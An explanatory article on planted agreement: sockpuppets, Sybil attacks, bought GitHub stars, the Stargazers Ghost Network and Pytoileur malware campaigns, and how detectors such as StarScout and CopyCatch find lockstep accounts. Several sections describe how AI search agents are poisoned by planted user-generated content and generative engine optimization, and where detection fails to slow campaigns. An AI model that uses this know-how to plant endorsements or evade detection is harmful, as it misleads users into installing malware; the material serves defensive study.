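# Fake accounts that vouch for software and websites: how planted agreement affects AI assistants and how it is detected

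## Sockpuppets, independent sources and how assistants check a file or website

A sockpuppet is an extra online account whose operator pretends it belongs to someone else. People use sockpuppets to praise their own work, sway opinion, get round bans, and vouch for software and websites. AI assistants now search the web before answering, so they also read some of these endorsements.

Suppose a security analyst asks an AI assistant whether an unfamiliar file-conversion tool is safe to download. The assistant searches the web and finds a Reddit thread in which someone recommends the tool, a programming answer on Stack Overflow that links to it, and a GitHub issue (a public comment thread attached to a software project) in which a user reports months of trouble-free use. It replies that the tool appears safe and cites all three. Agreement among three strangers on three sites would be decent evidence,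 but if one person wrote all three posts, the analyst has only one opinion, quite possibly that of whoever made the tool.

Corroboration means accepting a claim because more than one source supports it. Planted agreement abuses this by having one operator produce several posts or pages that support the same claim and appear independent. This is easy to do in user-generated content, meaning text that any registered user can publish, and all three of the assistant's sources are of that kind. Corroboration has its full value only under source independence, which means that, given the truth about the claim, one source's report does not depend on another's or on a common author. Two honest users of a safe tool will both tend to call it safe, and this match is harmless because it results from the tool being safe. Matching reports become a problem when they match for some other reason.

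### The Sybil attack

Computer scientists studied this problem before it became common on forums and with AI assistants. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) describes it in peer-to-peer networks, where computers store files and run computations for one another with no central operator. Such a network protects itself against a faulty machine by giving the same job to several machines. The paper distinguishes an entity, the actual machine, from an identity, the name under which that machine appears. Only identities are visible to the network, so a machine that appears under five names may receive all five copies of a file, and every copy is lost if that machine fails. A Sybil attack is the creation of many false identities to gain influence in a system that counts identities.

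Without a trusted agency to certify identities, the network can test each newcomer itself or accept newcomers for whom existing members vouch. A direct test sets a task that one machine could not do under two names at once, such as solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proves that such tests only limit the damage. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can still pass as ten participants. Unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, the attacker can also reuse the same machine to pass it under one name after another. Vouching is weaker still, because if three vouchers are enough to admit a newcomer, an attacker with three accepted identities can admit as many more as he likes. Douceur concludes that without a central authority Sybil attacks are always possible, except under assumptions about equal resources and tight coordination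 that no large system meets. A later review, *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, still found no universally applicable solution.

Votes and reputation points on a forum are vouchers in Douceur's sense, since accounts give them to other accounts. His proof only partly applies to forums, because it assumes that the only information about other machines on a network comes from the messages they send. The company that runs a forum also has network addresses and a history of what each account did and when. A coordination signal is a measurable trace that links accounts to one operator, such as shared timing, targets, wording or network address. Lockstep behaviour, in which a group of accounts acts on the same targets within the same short periods, is one pattern that produces such signals. The analyst's assistant, like any other visitor to the site, can see some of these traces, such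 as wording and posting times, but not the network addresses.

### From search results to a verdict

An assistant of this kind is a search agent, a language model that searches the web, reads the results and writes an answer from them. This is closely related to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from passages retrieved from a document collection and placed in its input. A search agent uses the web as its collection and can search it repeatedly.

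The companies that sell these systems document how they search the web. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the manual page for its Claude models, the model first decides from the question whether to search. Anthropic's servers run the query and return the results, and the model may search again before it writes an answer with citations. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and comparative research can take ten or more. In newer versions, the model can also write code to filter the results, so only part of them reaches its input. OpenAI's equivalent tool lets reasoning models search, open a page and look for text within it. Microsoft also describes a faster mode, in which the model passes the user's question straight to the search tool and answers from the top-ranked sources without planning.

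A planted text can influence the verdict only through exposure, meaning that it is among the results returned to the assistant. Exposure takes an operator less work than old-fashioned search spam did. *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of one network of planted articles, explains that a spammer had to push a page up the rankings, which usually meant running or breaking into websites and building links to them. An article aimed at an AI search engine only has to be among the pages the engine retrieves, and its author can publish it on a platform the engine already trusts. Writing web content so that AI systems will find it, cite it or repeat it is called generative engine optimization. It is already sold as a service, and *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) identified 13 providers in a survey that ran from January 2025 to March 2026.

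The model receives little information about each source it retrieves. A result from Anthropic's tool contains the address, the title, the date of the site's last update and the content. The page may show a username, but no field records who controls the account. An analyst sees even less, because OpenAI's inline citations show only the most relevant references, and the full list of consulted pages is often longer. *GEO-Flag* (2026) similarly objects that generative search shows less of where information came from than a conventional results page, which lists competing sources side by side. In its example, an operator publishes a false claim on one website and cites that page from another, so the link works but adds no evidence for the claim.

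Running more searches protects an assistant less than one might expect. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examined agents that run many searches to compile a long report, and found that the searches often converge on a very small part of the web that outsiders can edit. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed one false page at the top of the search results in an artificial web where truthful articles remained available. In one trace, GPT-4o ran a single search, read the false page and gave its figure with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still gave the false figure. These traces illustrate two weaknesses, stopping the search too early and weighing sources badly, but both models are well behind current ones, so the traces don't reliably show how often today's assistants fail in either way.

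Researchers usually score such tests by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the assistant endorses the attacker's planted claim. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), which includes a test with three agreeing sources of different types, counts a hedged recommendation as an endorsement. That seems right for the analyst's case, because an analyst who is told "It looks safe, but check with your IT department" will still install the tool.

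### Testimony and direct examination

Everything the assistant found about the conversion tool is testimony, meaning what people say about it. This includes posts, votes and the stars that GitHub users give projects to show approval. Direct examination looks at the file itself. An examiner can check the file's digital signature, which ties it to the holder of a signing key and shows whether anyone has altered it since it was signed. The examiner can also read the file's code or run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer set up for watching what a program does.

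AI systems can do this second kind of work too. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025) describes a prototype agent that reverse engineers a file without any clues about its origin or purpose, then decides whether it is malicious or benign. According to ITPro's *Microsoft quietly launched an AI agent that can detect and reverse engineer malware*, the agent first classifies the file and notes its structure, then uses the open source tools angr and Ghidra to reconstruct its control flow graph, a map of the paths the program can take as it runs.

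Planted posts and bought stars can change a file's reputation but not its contents, so a sandbox will record the same network connections whatever anyone has written on Reddit. Signatures have a further advantage where a certificate authority has checked the key holder's identity, because the authority is the kind of trusted agency that Douceur argued is necessary, and a vote count has no such agency behind it.

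It is easy to mistake a report of an examination for an examination. A sockpuppet can post that it ran the tool in a sandbox and found nothing, just as it can post anything else. An assistant equipped only with web search can read such reports but can't run the file itself. None of the actions in OpenAI's search tool, for example, executes a file. Assistants built for security teams can also use the open web, and Microsoft lists it among the sources available to its Security Copilot.

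Planted posts can also affect how an examiner interprets an accurate observation. ITPro notes that a software feature may have both benign and malicious purposes. For example, help-desk programs and spying programs both control another computer remotely. To tell them apart, the examiner has to find out what the software is for, often from project pages and user comments. Direct examination also has limits. A signature identifies the signer but not the signer's intentions. A sandbox shows what the program did on one occasion, and reading published code reveals what is in the download only if the download was built from that code.

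### The arithmetic of agreement

The standard measure of how much a piece of evidence should change an analyst's confidence in a claim is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that a user calls a benign tool safe with probability 0.9 and a malicious one safe with probability 0.3. The second probability is well above zero because malware can do its advertised job while hiding the harm it does. One favourable post then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3, in favour of the tool being benign. The ratios multiply when posts are independent, so three favourable posts have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. An analyst who began at even odds would now be about 96% confident that the tool is benign.

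Now suppose there is a 0.2 probability that a malicious tool's developer planted all the posts. If the tool is malicious, three favourable reports mean either that the developer planted them or that he did not and three honest users were all fooled. The probability of three favourable reports is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027 = 0.2216, and the likelihood ratio falls to 0.729/0.2216, about 3.3. Three posts on three sites are now only slightly stronger evidence than one honest post was before, and the analyst who began at even odds should be about 77% confident that the tool is not malicious. For n unanimous reports, the ratio is 0.9ⁿ / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3ⁿ).

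| Unanimous favourable reports | Likelihood ratio if all are independent | Likelihood ratio if a malicious author plants them all with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 243 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1.7 |
| 16 | about 43 million | 0.9 |

The ratio in the right-hand column peaks at three reports and then declines. Honest people sometimes disagree even about good software, so a benign tool would get ten favourable reports out of ten only about 35% of the time, whereas planted reports always agree. As reports accumulate, the chance that honest users were all fooled approaches zero, but the 0.2 for planted reports stays fixed and comes to dominate the sum. From the sixteenth report onward the ratio is below 1, so unanimous praise counts as evidence that the tool is malicious.

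Even if the chance of planting is only one in fifty, the ratio peaks at about 26, with five reports, so no amount of unanimous praise is as strong as three reports known to be independent. The model is much more fragile when reports are mixed. Adding one complaint to nine favourable reports raises the ratio to about 3,500, because in the model the operator never plants a complaint. A real operator could, so that figure is unreliable. A rule that trusted mixed reviews over perfect ones would stop working once operators learned of it.

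### Why more agreement can mean less evidence

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out the general version of this effect. It depends on a hidden failure state, a rare condition under which the measurements come out the same way whatever the truth is. Their first example is a Roman pot dug up in Britain. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time, so the archaeologists repeat it. But 1% of pots come from makers who, during production, added the element that the test detects, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. If every result is positive, confidence in a British origin rises until the fifth test and then falls back towards 50%, because contamination has become the better explanation for the unbroken run.

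Gunn and colleagues applied the same calculation to police line-ups. They used an earlier experiment in which eyewitnesses picked out the real culprit 52% of the time, and estimated that the witnesses picked an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They then supposed that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds of guilt, confidence begins to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is this badly run, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, that a defendant went free if all 23 judges condemned him. They admit that their curves for the court are unlikely to be exact, since judges talk to each other.

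Their last example comes from cryptography, where an adversary may supply a number and claim that it is prime. A standard test exposes a false claim at least three times in four, so repeating it should make the chance of error arbitrarily small. But a stray memory error can make the computer accept every number, and they put the probability of that over a month at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³. Repeating the test cannot reduce the chance of error below this figure, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the error rate that cryptographers aim for. The analyst who asks her assistant to search again is in much the same position, because if the first posts were planted, more posts by the same operator add no independent evidence.

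A badly run line-up is as likely with an innocent suspect as with a guilty one, so confidence eventually returns to where it started. Gunn and colleagues also consider a failure that is correlated with the truth: if 80% of contaminated pots were British, confidence that a pot is British would settle at 80% after a long run of positive results. Planting is correlated with the truth too, because a malicious author has more reason to plant posts than an honest one. Unanimity that lasts long enough should therefore leave the analyst more suspicious than she was at the outset. It is hard to say how soon that happens, because Gunn and colleagues chose an all-or-nothing failure for simplicity and warn that with partial biases the result depends heavily on how those biases are distributed. Planting two posts among thirty honest ones is a partial bias and does much less damage.

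### How people treat repetition of one source

This would matter little if readers discounted repetition on their own. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether they do, in five experiments with 240 online participants each. In the first, people read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. One group read four favourable articles, each citing a different expert, and one unfavourable article. A second group read the same set, except that all four favourable articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would improve.

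People who had read four separate experts were 15 points more confident than the third group, and those who had read one expert four times were 13 points more confident. The two-point difference was not statistically significant. Participants could pick out the names of the cited experts well above chance, so inattention does not explain the similar gains. The idea that journalists vet whom they quote does not fully explain them either, because the gains were still 12 and 11 points when Yousif and colleagues replaced the articles with student essays on a Swedish tax proposal.

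Reminders helped a little at best. In the third experiment, participants had to identify the sources before giving their rating. Repetition of one expert still added 11 points, against 14 for separate experts, though a partial discount emerged once the researchers excluded the most extreme ratings. In the fourth, half the participants said beforehand that articles citing different sources would be more believable than articles sharing one. Their ratings rose by 20 points for separate experts and by 14 for the repeated one. Yousif and colleagues report no significant difference between the two, but with about 80 people and a six-point gap, the result is about as consistent with a modest discount as with none. It does show that these people didn't ignore repetition altogether, though by their own stated view they largely should have.

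The fifth experiment had the opposite result. Its articles reported whether a bear had appeared on a school campus, and four articles that relied on one student witness added only 4 points, compared with 23 for four separate witnesses. People seem to discount repetition quite well when a bystander could see whether the claim is true. A claim that a download is safe is more like the claims about the economy, because the harm that matters, such as a stolen password, is mostly invisible to the user. This is so even when a post has the form of an eyewitness report, such as "I installed it and had no problems".

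Yousif and colleagues also made the task easier than it is on the open web, since they printed the shared source in every article and formatted it to look like a link, whereas sockpuppets are used to hide the shared source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that language models also favour repeated claims, and that instructing them to consider the source's credibility reduces this bias but does not remove it.

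## Ghost accounts and bought stars on GitHub

In July 2024 the security company Check Point described a network of more than 3,000 GitHub accounts that spread malware and vouched for it. Customers supplied a malicious file or link, and the network gave it a respectable-looking page that many accounts appeared to endorse. Terefos (2024), in *Stargazers Ghost Network*, named the operator Stargazer Goblin and called the accounts ghosts. In a short period of monitoring, he found them active in more than 2,200 malicious repositories.

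A repository is a project's collection of files. Its front page displays the README, the owner's description of the project. Other users can star the repository, fork it (copy it into their own account) or watch it (subscribe to its updates). The ghost accounts did all three and also left approving reactions on download pages. A star contains no words, so an operator can plant thousands without inventing any user's story. The quantity also led to this operator's discovery, because Terefos first became suspicious when he saw how many stars such odd repositories had.

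### How the network survived bans

The operator split each campaign among accounts with different roles. In one arrangement that Terefos analyzed, the first account owned the phishing page, a README advertising a tool that supposedly raised the reader's view counts on social platforms. A second account hosted the page's image, and a third hosted the malware in a password-protected archive so that automatic scanners could not inspect it. A typical campaign also had an account that edited the download link and a varying number that supplied stars and forks.

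GitHub usually found the account hosting the malware first, banned it and removed everything it hosted. The starred page stayed online because it contained only text, a picture and a link, and another account soon changed the link to a new copy of the malware. One repository had six such links between 28 May and 10 June 2024, and Terefos thought the operator had automated the replacements. From May 2024 onwards GitHub took down about 1,559 of the repositories and their accounts, but he still found 211 distributing malicious links in June.

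Around January 2024 the network spread Atlantida, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and infected more than 1,300 people in under four days. In May and June about 120 ghost accounts promoted repositories that led to another password stealer, Rhadamanthys. The attackers' statistics page recorded 1,061 launches of their downloader in two weeks, which may include repeat launches by the same victim. We can't tell from these figures how much the stars mattered, because the Atlantida links probably reached people through the chat service Discord, and Terefos had no comparison group who saw the same pages without stars.

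Many of the ghosts were stolen accounts of real people. One was created in 2019, and its owner published an ordinary project in February 2021 from a UTC+8 time zone. In June 2024, somebody in a UTC+3 time zone added a malware link to that project's README. Terefos found more than 1,100 accounts that each had the same nearly empty repository, named after the account with a "1" added, and concluded that the operator had probably used it to test stolen logins. Checking an account's age is therefore weak protection, because a stolen account comes with years of genuine history.

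Such history was also cheap. An advertisement on a criminal forum, first posted in July 2023, offered 100 stars for $10 and a trusted account with an "aged" repository for $2. From these prices and the activity he could see, Terefos estimated that the operator made about $8,000 between mid-May and mid-June 2024 and about $100,000 over the network's life. The $100,000 estimate is probably too low unless the network's earlier business was very small. A year at $8,000 a month comes to $96,000, the network was by then nearly two years old, and Terefos believed that $8,000 was only a small fraction of that month's real income.

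### Networks of the same design in 2025

The network kept operating after the takedowns. *Fake Minecraft mods distributed by the Stargazers Ghost Network* (Hořejší and Terefos, 2025) describes a campaign that began in March 2025 and offered add-ons for the video game Minecraft, again from repositories that several accounts had starred. The add-ons stole game logins, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers' code fetched an address from a public text-sharing site each time it ran, and the site's counter passed 1,500, which Hořejší and Terefos treat as a rough upper limit on the number of victims.

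An analyst who distrusted the stars and examined the file would also have found nothing at first. No antivirus engine on VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products, flagged the first-stage program. The program could run only inside Minecraft, which the sandboxes had not installed, and it shut itself down if it detected a virtual machine, the simulated computer on which sandboxes usually rely. A clean result was therefore weak evidence that the file was safe. Hořejší and Terefos learned more by installing the game and taking the program's code apart.

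Check Point found the same division of labour on YouTube. *Dissecting YouTube's Malware Distribution Network* (Terefos, 2025) identified more than 3,000 malicious videos, most of which YouTube has since removed. Some accounts uploaded the videos, some published posts with download links and archive passwords, and others added likes and friendly comments. The network had been active since about 2021, and the number of new videos in 2025 had tripled by October. Most of its accounts were stolen. One stolen channel, with about 129,000 subscribers, posted a video offering a free copy of Adobe Photoshop that drew 291,155 views.

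This network also planted written endorsements, which an AI assistant can quote, and they can be hard to tell from honest mistakes by real users. One video advertised cryptocurrency software that did not work, yet most of its 42 comments urged viewers to install it. Satisfied users could not plausibly have written those comments. The Photoshop download, however, contained a working pirated copy alongside the malware, and Terefos could not tell whether its 54 comments came from ghost accounts or from real people who had infected their computers without noticing.

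### The market for GitHub stars

Stargazer Goblin was one seller among many. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) identifies about a dozen providers found through a Google search. In July 2024, they charged from about ten cents to two dollars a star, usually in batches of 50 or 100. Other people trade stars in exchange groups, and companies have offered gifts to anyone who stars their project. GitHub forbids all of these practices, and the paper counts the resulting stars as fake because they don't reflect real use or appreciation.

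Start-ups buy stars because investors treat the count as a sign of a promising product, and some programmers buy them to improve their job applications. Malware distributors buy them too. In one repository that stole cryptocurrency, He and colleagues judged at least 109 of the 111 stars to be fake. At the lowest prices, those would have cost about $11. One user, presumably a victim, had opened an issue there warning of hidden malware. The warning was more useful than the star count, but a reader who looked only at the count would have missed it.

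### What StarScout looks for

He and his colleagues built a program called StarScout to find bought stars across all of GitHub. It uses GHArchive, a public record of GitHub activity. The final version of the study, for a conference in April 2026, covers 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. A visitor to a repository, or an AI assistant that opens the page, can't easily tell a bought star from a real one, but StarScout can look for patterns by comparing what the same accounts did elsewhere.

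StarScout searches for two signatures. The low-activity signature matches accounts that starred one repository and took at most one other action, in the same repository on the same day. Many real people also register, star something and never return, so StarScout ignores this signature unless a repository has at least 50 such stars. He et al. chose 50 because merchants often will not sell fewer, although one of the seven merchants whose terms they list accepted orders of 20.

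The lockstep signature catches accounts that a merchant reuses. Formally, a group of accounts U and a group of repositories R are in lockstep if

- U contains at least n accounts and R at least m repositories, and
- for every repository r in R there is a starting time t such that at least ρn of the accounts starred r between t and t + Δt.

With n = 50, m = 10, ρ = 0.5 and Δt = 30 days, StarScout looks for groups of at least 50 accounts and at least ten repositories, where each repository received stars from at least 25 of those accounts within a 30-day period. The rationale is that a merchant has a limited stock of accounts and has promised quick delivery, so the same accounts must repeatedly appear together.

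Fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal, so StarScout applies a final filter to avoid wrongly accusing those projects of buying stars. It keeps a repository only if, in at least one month, the repository received more than 50 suspected stars and they made up more than half of that month's total. Suspected stars must also exceed 10% of all the stars the repository ever received.

### The lockstep search, step by step

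The search itself comes from Facebook. Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, designed it to find groups of accounts that inflated the number of Likes on Facebook Pages. Checking every possible group is hopeless, because the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly for large data. CopyCatch instead starts small and improves its guess:

1. Pick one Like at random and note its Page and time.
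2. Collect users who Liked the same Page at about that time.
3. See which other Pages these users Liked at about the same times as one another, and keep the m Pages that the most users share.
4. For each of those Pages, move the time window to the average time of the group's Likes.
5. Go through all users again and keep those who fall inside the windows on a large enough share of the m Pages.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the group settles or a fixed number of rounds has passed, and report it if it has at least n users.

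Facebook ran this from many random starting points at once, since several unrelated attacks may be under way. StarScout replaces Pages with repositories and Likes with stars. The definitions differ slightly. CopyCatch requires each user to match on a set share of the Pages, whereas StarScout requires each repository to have a set number of stars from the group.

The time window matters more than one might expect. This example uses two invented accounts, A and B, and the dates on which they starred seven repositories.

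| Repository | Account A | Account B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular web framework | 4 February 2023 | 19 October 2023 | 257 days |
| Popular code editor | 11 March 2023 | 2 June 2024 | 449 days |
| Cryptocurrency bot | 3 May 2024 | 5 May 2024 | 2 days |
| Game cheat | 3 May 2024 | 6 May 2024 | 3 days |
| Pirated photo editor | 20 May 2024 | 21 May 2024 | 1 day |
| Machine-learning tutorial | 8 January 2024 | none | |
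| Database library | none | 14 April 2024 | |

Without regard to dates, accounts A and B share five of seven repositories, an overlap of 71%. Two honest web developers could share just as many, because people in their field star the same famous tools. With a 30-day window, the overlap between A and B falls to three of seven, or 43%, while the overlap between the developers, who found their tools months apart, would fall to zero. The window removes agreement that comes from common interests, so whatever remains needs another explanation.

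CopyCatch counts matches and ignores everything else. If A and B starred another 50 famous projects at unrelated times, the percentage would shrink but the three close matches would remain. *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* (2014), which proposes a rival method, accepts that CopyCatch can handle this kind of camouflage. *Catching Worms, Trojan Horses and PUPs* (2016) supports the use of timing. It looked for campaigns that silently install software and found that grouping accounts or machines by shared connections alone made coordinated behaviour hard to pinpoint.

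Three close matches between two accounts are weak evidence, because two friends who play the same game could produce them. StarScout therefore requires at least 50 accounts and ten repositories before it reports anything.

### How much the search limits an attacker

Each Page has its own time window, so an operator cannot avoid detection by pausing between orders. Beutel and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical rule that forbids 20 accounts from all Liking the same five Pages, with the Likes on each Page falling within one week. Suppose an operator with 1,000 accounts wants all of them to Like 100 Pages, for a total of 100,000 Likes. He can use every account on the first four Pages, because the rule requires five. He can then use only 19 accounts on each further Page within a week, because a 20th would complete the forbidden pattern. For N accounts and M Pages, with limits of n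 accounts and m Pages, their formula gives a maximum of (m − 1)N + (n − 1)M − (n − 1)(m − 1) Likes, which here is 4,000 + 1,900 − 76, or 5,824. Any further Likes have to arrive slowly, at under three per Page per day.

This bound assumes that the operator fills one Page after another and that the search catches every group that breaks the rule. A cleverer arrangement could do better. Working out how much better is a version of a problem that the mathematician Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951 and that nobody has solved in general.

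In practice the search also misses groups. CopyCatch finds at most one group from each starting point, so its results depend on where it starts. *Catching Worms, Trojan Horses and PUPs* reimplemented CopyCatch and gave it starting points from 470 groups that the paper's own method had found, of which CopyCatch recovered 139. That comparison comes from a competitor, and Facebook got better results by running the search repeatedly. After the eleventh run on the same data, on average only 13% of the users caught in each further run had not been caught before, which suggests that the earlier runs had found most of what the search could find.

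Beutel and colleagues also examined 22 randomly chosen groups by hand and found deceit behind all of them. Five groups consisted of fake accounts, and the other 17 came from malicious browser extensions, stolen passwords and similar tricks played on real users. Lockstep behaviour therefore suggests that the accounts are under common control, but it doesn't show whether they belong to real people. This fits what Terefos later found on GitHub. The result is encouraging, though a sample this small is still compatible with one in eight flagged groups being a false alarm.

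### What StarScout found

StarScout flagged about 6 million stars on 26,254 repositories, 4.93 million of them through the lockstep signature. In a final filter, He and colleagues removed cases in which a repository had probably not bought its stars, leaving 3.81 million stars, 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts. The well-known figure of six million is the count before this filter. Most of the activity dates from 2024. That July, one in six repositories that received at least 50 stars had run a fake star campaign.

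StarScout was tested on data from the Stargazers Ghost Network, where it found 688 of 847 repositories (81%) and 11,903 of 15,672 suspicious accounts (76%). These are good results, but every repository on the list had more than 50 stars, so the test could not measure how many smaller orders StarScout misses. It also covered only one malware operation, and a start-up that buys stars for prestige may leave different traces.

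Measuring false alarms was harder, since nobody can tell from a star whether someone paid for it. Hao He and colleagues instead checked what share of the flagged repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, and compared it with the share for randomly chosen ones.

| Share deleted | Before the final filter | After the final filter | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories, low-activity signature | 14.4% | 79.4% | 5.0% |
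| Repositories, lockstep signature | 82.0% | 90.7% | 5.0% |
| All flagged repositories | 70.1% | 90.4% | 5.0% |
| Accounts, low-activity signature | 19.2% | 72.3% | 3.5% |
| Accounts, lockstep signature | 23.0% | 48.8% | 3.5% |
| All flagged accounts | 18.8% | 57.1% | 3.5% |

The low-activity signature is clearly weak without the filter. The 90% deletion figure is strong evidence that StarScout finds bad repositories but weaker evidence that it correctly identifies bought stars, because owners can delete their own repositories and GitHub removes malware and pirated software whether or not anyone bought stars for it. The evidence about accounts is even weaker, since about half of those in lockstep groups had not been deleted. Hao He and colleagues suggest that this may be because StarScout is less accurate with sophisticated accounts or because GitHub gives priority to removing malware.

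### What the fake stars promoted

About 84% of the promoted repositories were active for less than ten days. He and colleagues infer that most of the deleted ones were malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. They relied mainly on the repositories' names because the contents were gone. The telltale words they list, such as "crack", "bot" and "hack", occur about 7,800 times in the names of some 16,800 deleted repositories, and a name may contain several, so fewer than half of the names include any of them. The inference is still reasonable because similarly named repositories that survived did contain malware, but the claim that most of the deleted ones were malware is an estimate.

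The evidence is better for the 1,783 surviving repositories. He and colleagues read the READMEs of every one that had reached GitHub's trending list or was linked from a published software package, and they also read those of a random sample of 299 from the rest. In that sample, 31% were spam or phishing. Many of the others were AI projects, blockchain software, tools or tutorials that looked legitimate.

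A language model, o3-mini, served as a second reader. It agreed with the human reader fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but it sometimes missed better-disguised phishing repositories whose READMEs looked legitimate. Today's models are much stronger, but a README is the owner's own description of the repository, and a careful enough forgery gives any reader little to notice. One repository looked like a machine-learning project for six months before a malware link appeared in it, and until then neither the README nor the files would have shown that it was malicious.

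### Whether fake stars attract real ones

He and colleagues next tested whether fake stars lead to real ones. Using monthly data, they estimated how a repository's earlier real and fake stars predicted its new real stars, controlling for lasting differences between repositories. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the next month and 0.15% more the month after. For a 1% increase in fake stars, the figures were 0.07% and 0.03%. From the third month on, past real stars still predicted slightly more new real stars, while a 1% increase in past fake stars predicted about 0.04% fewer.

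Buying stars appears to help a repository for two months and then hurt it, but He and colleagues do not claim causation, since an inexperienced developer might both buy stars and fail to build anything people want. The calculation also needs several months of data for each repository, so it leaves out the typical malware page, which is gone within ten days. The results therefore concern lasting reputation, whereas a malware distributor needs only a few hundred people to trust a page this week and is unaffected by the later penalty.

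Fake stars rarely seem to get a project widely noticed or used. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared in an archive of GitHub's trending list, although the archive covers just five programming languages. Another 229 had links from published software packages, but about 70% of those packages had no other package in the same registry depending on them. He and colleagues also found no case of fake stars helping someone win a maintainer's trust, as invented contributors did in the XZ Utils backdoor.

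### Where the method fails

Slow campaigns are the most predictable gap. A lockstep search with a time window catches only groups that act quickly enough, so an operator who works more slowly goes unnoticed. *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* points out that good thresholds are hard to choose and that stealthy attacks can stay below them. Working slowly is hard for a seller, however. Of the six merchants in He and colleagues' list that stated a delivery time, five promised a week or less. Malware distributors who expect their page to be banned within days cannot wait months for stars, so the time window probably hinders them more than start-ups that want to look popular next year.

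Real users who are paid to star project after project form a lockstep group like any other, but those who accept a single reward are harder to detect. When a company offers a small gift for a star, thousands of people may each accept once, from accounts with long and varied histories that fit neither signature. *Social Fingerprinting* (2017) reports that newer social-media bots look genuine individually and stand out only as a group, and people who accept one gift barely form a group. Their stars are fake only because of the motive, which activity logs don't record. He and colleagues count such stars as fake but did not measure how many of them StarScout finds.

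Honest crowds can cause the opposite error, in which genuine stars are flagged as fake. When a project makes the news, thousands of people may star it on the same day, and some will have registered just to do so. One such event is unlikely to trigger the lockstep signature, which requires ten repositories. The risk is higher when a popular newsletter recommends ten new tools and the same readers star all of them that week. The low-activity signature has no such requirement, so a new project starred mostly by newcomers to GitHub could exceed 50 suspected stars and then fail the final filter too. He and colleagues accept that some of their cases may be innocent, and they calculate that even a program that was right 99% of the time would wrongly flag about 180 repositories.

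For this reason they do not think their evidence is enough to punish anyone. They reported 130 phishing repositories to GitHub, all of which were gone by August 2025, but did not report repositories that were merely suspicious. Socket, a security company that worked with them, treats a history of fake stars as a reason for its customers to re-examine a piece of software. An AI assistant could reasonably treat it the same way. Settling individual cases would require GitHub's private records, such as network addresses.

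## Malware recommended on Stack Overflow, Reddit and developer blogs

Stars can make a malicious page look popular, but a written recommendation can also send readers to that page and tell them what to install. Three malware campaigns reported in 2024 and 2025 relied on such recommendations, though they differed in how many people appeared to agree, where the recommendations were posted and whom they were meant to convince.

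| Campaign | Apparent voices | Where the recommendations appeared | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pytoileur, May 2024 | One account, three answers | Stack Overflow | Programmers who had asked for help |
| Staged Reddit threads, January 2025 | Two or three invented users per page | 529 imitation pages, none of them on Reddit | People looking for a program to download |
| Fake Solana interface, 2024–2025 | Several invented developers | GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium | Cryptocurrency programmers and, apparently, their AI tools |

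### Pytoileur

Pytoileur was a malicious package on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install other people's code. Its author described it as a tool for managing programming interfaces, but it downloaded a Windows program that stole browser data and tried to get into accounts at services such as Coinbase and PayPal.

According to Sonatype's *PyPI Crypto-Stealer Targets Windows Users, Revives Malware Campaign* (2024), the PyPI user PhilipsPY joined on 25 May 2024 and published only one package, pytoileur. Sonatype, which sells software that screens packages, flagged it on the day it appeared and wrote about it the next day, when it had 264 downloads. By then a Stack Overflow account called EstAYA G, about two days old, had answered three requests for debugging help by telling people to install pytoileur, which had nothing to do with their problems. PyPI's maintainers removed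 a version on 28 May, but the author uploaded it again with the same functions. CyberMaterial's *Malicious Python Package Targets Crypto* (2024), published on 30 May, gives a total of 316 downloads.

The download count is not the number of victims, because mirror sites and security scanners download new packages automatically and the malware was written for Windows. Nobody has reported how many of the downloads came from people who had read the Stack Overflow answers.

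Sonatype linked the two accounts because both were new and each had served a single purpose, according to a statement quoted in Masterhacks' *Hackers aprovechan StackOverflow para promover un paquete Python malicioso*. Sonatype concedes that pseudonymous accounts are hard to attribute with certainty without the logs. The age of the accounts is weak evidence, since many people register on both sites every week. Their single purpose is much stronger evidence, because such a new package had hardly any users who could recommend it honestly, least of all for three problems it could not solve. This ties EstAYA G to the campaign but doesn't show that EstAYA G wrote the package, since a hired accomplice would have left the same traces.

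If the author did run both accounts, EstAYA G was a sockpuppet, and the only one. It answered three different questions, so each questioner saw advice from one stranger, not an apparent consensus. An assistant that searched for the package by name might have retrieved all three answers and counted them as recommendations from three people. It could have avoided this mistake by checking the usernames, which were all the same.

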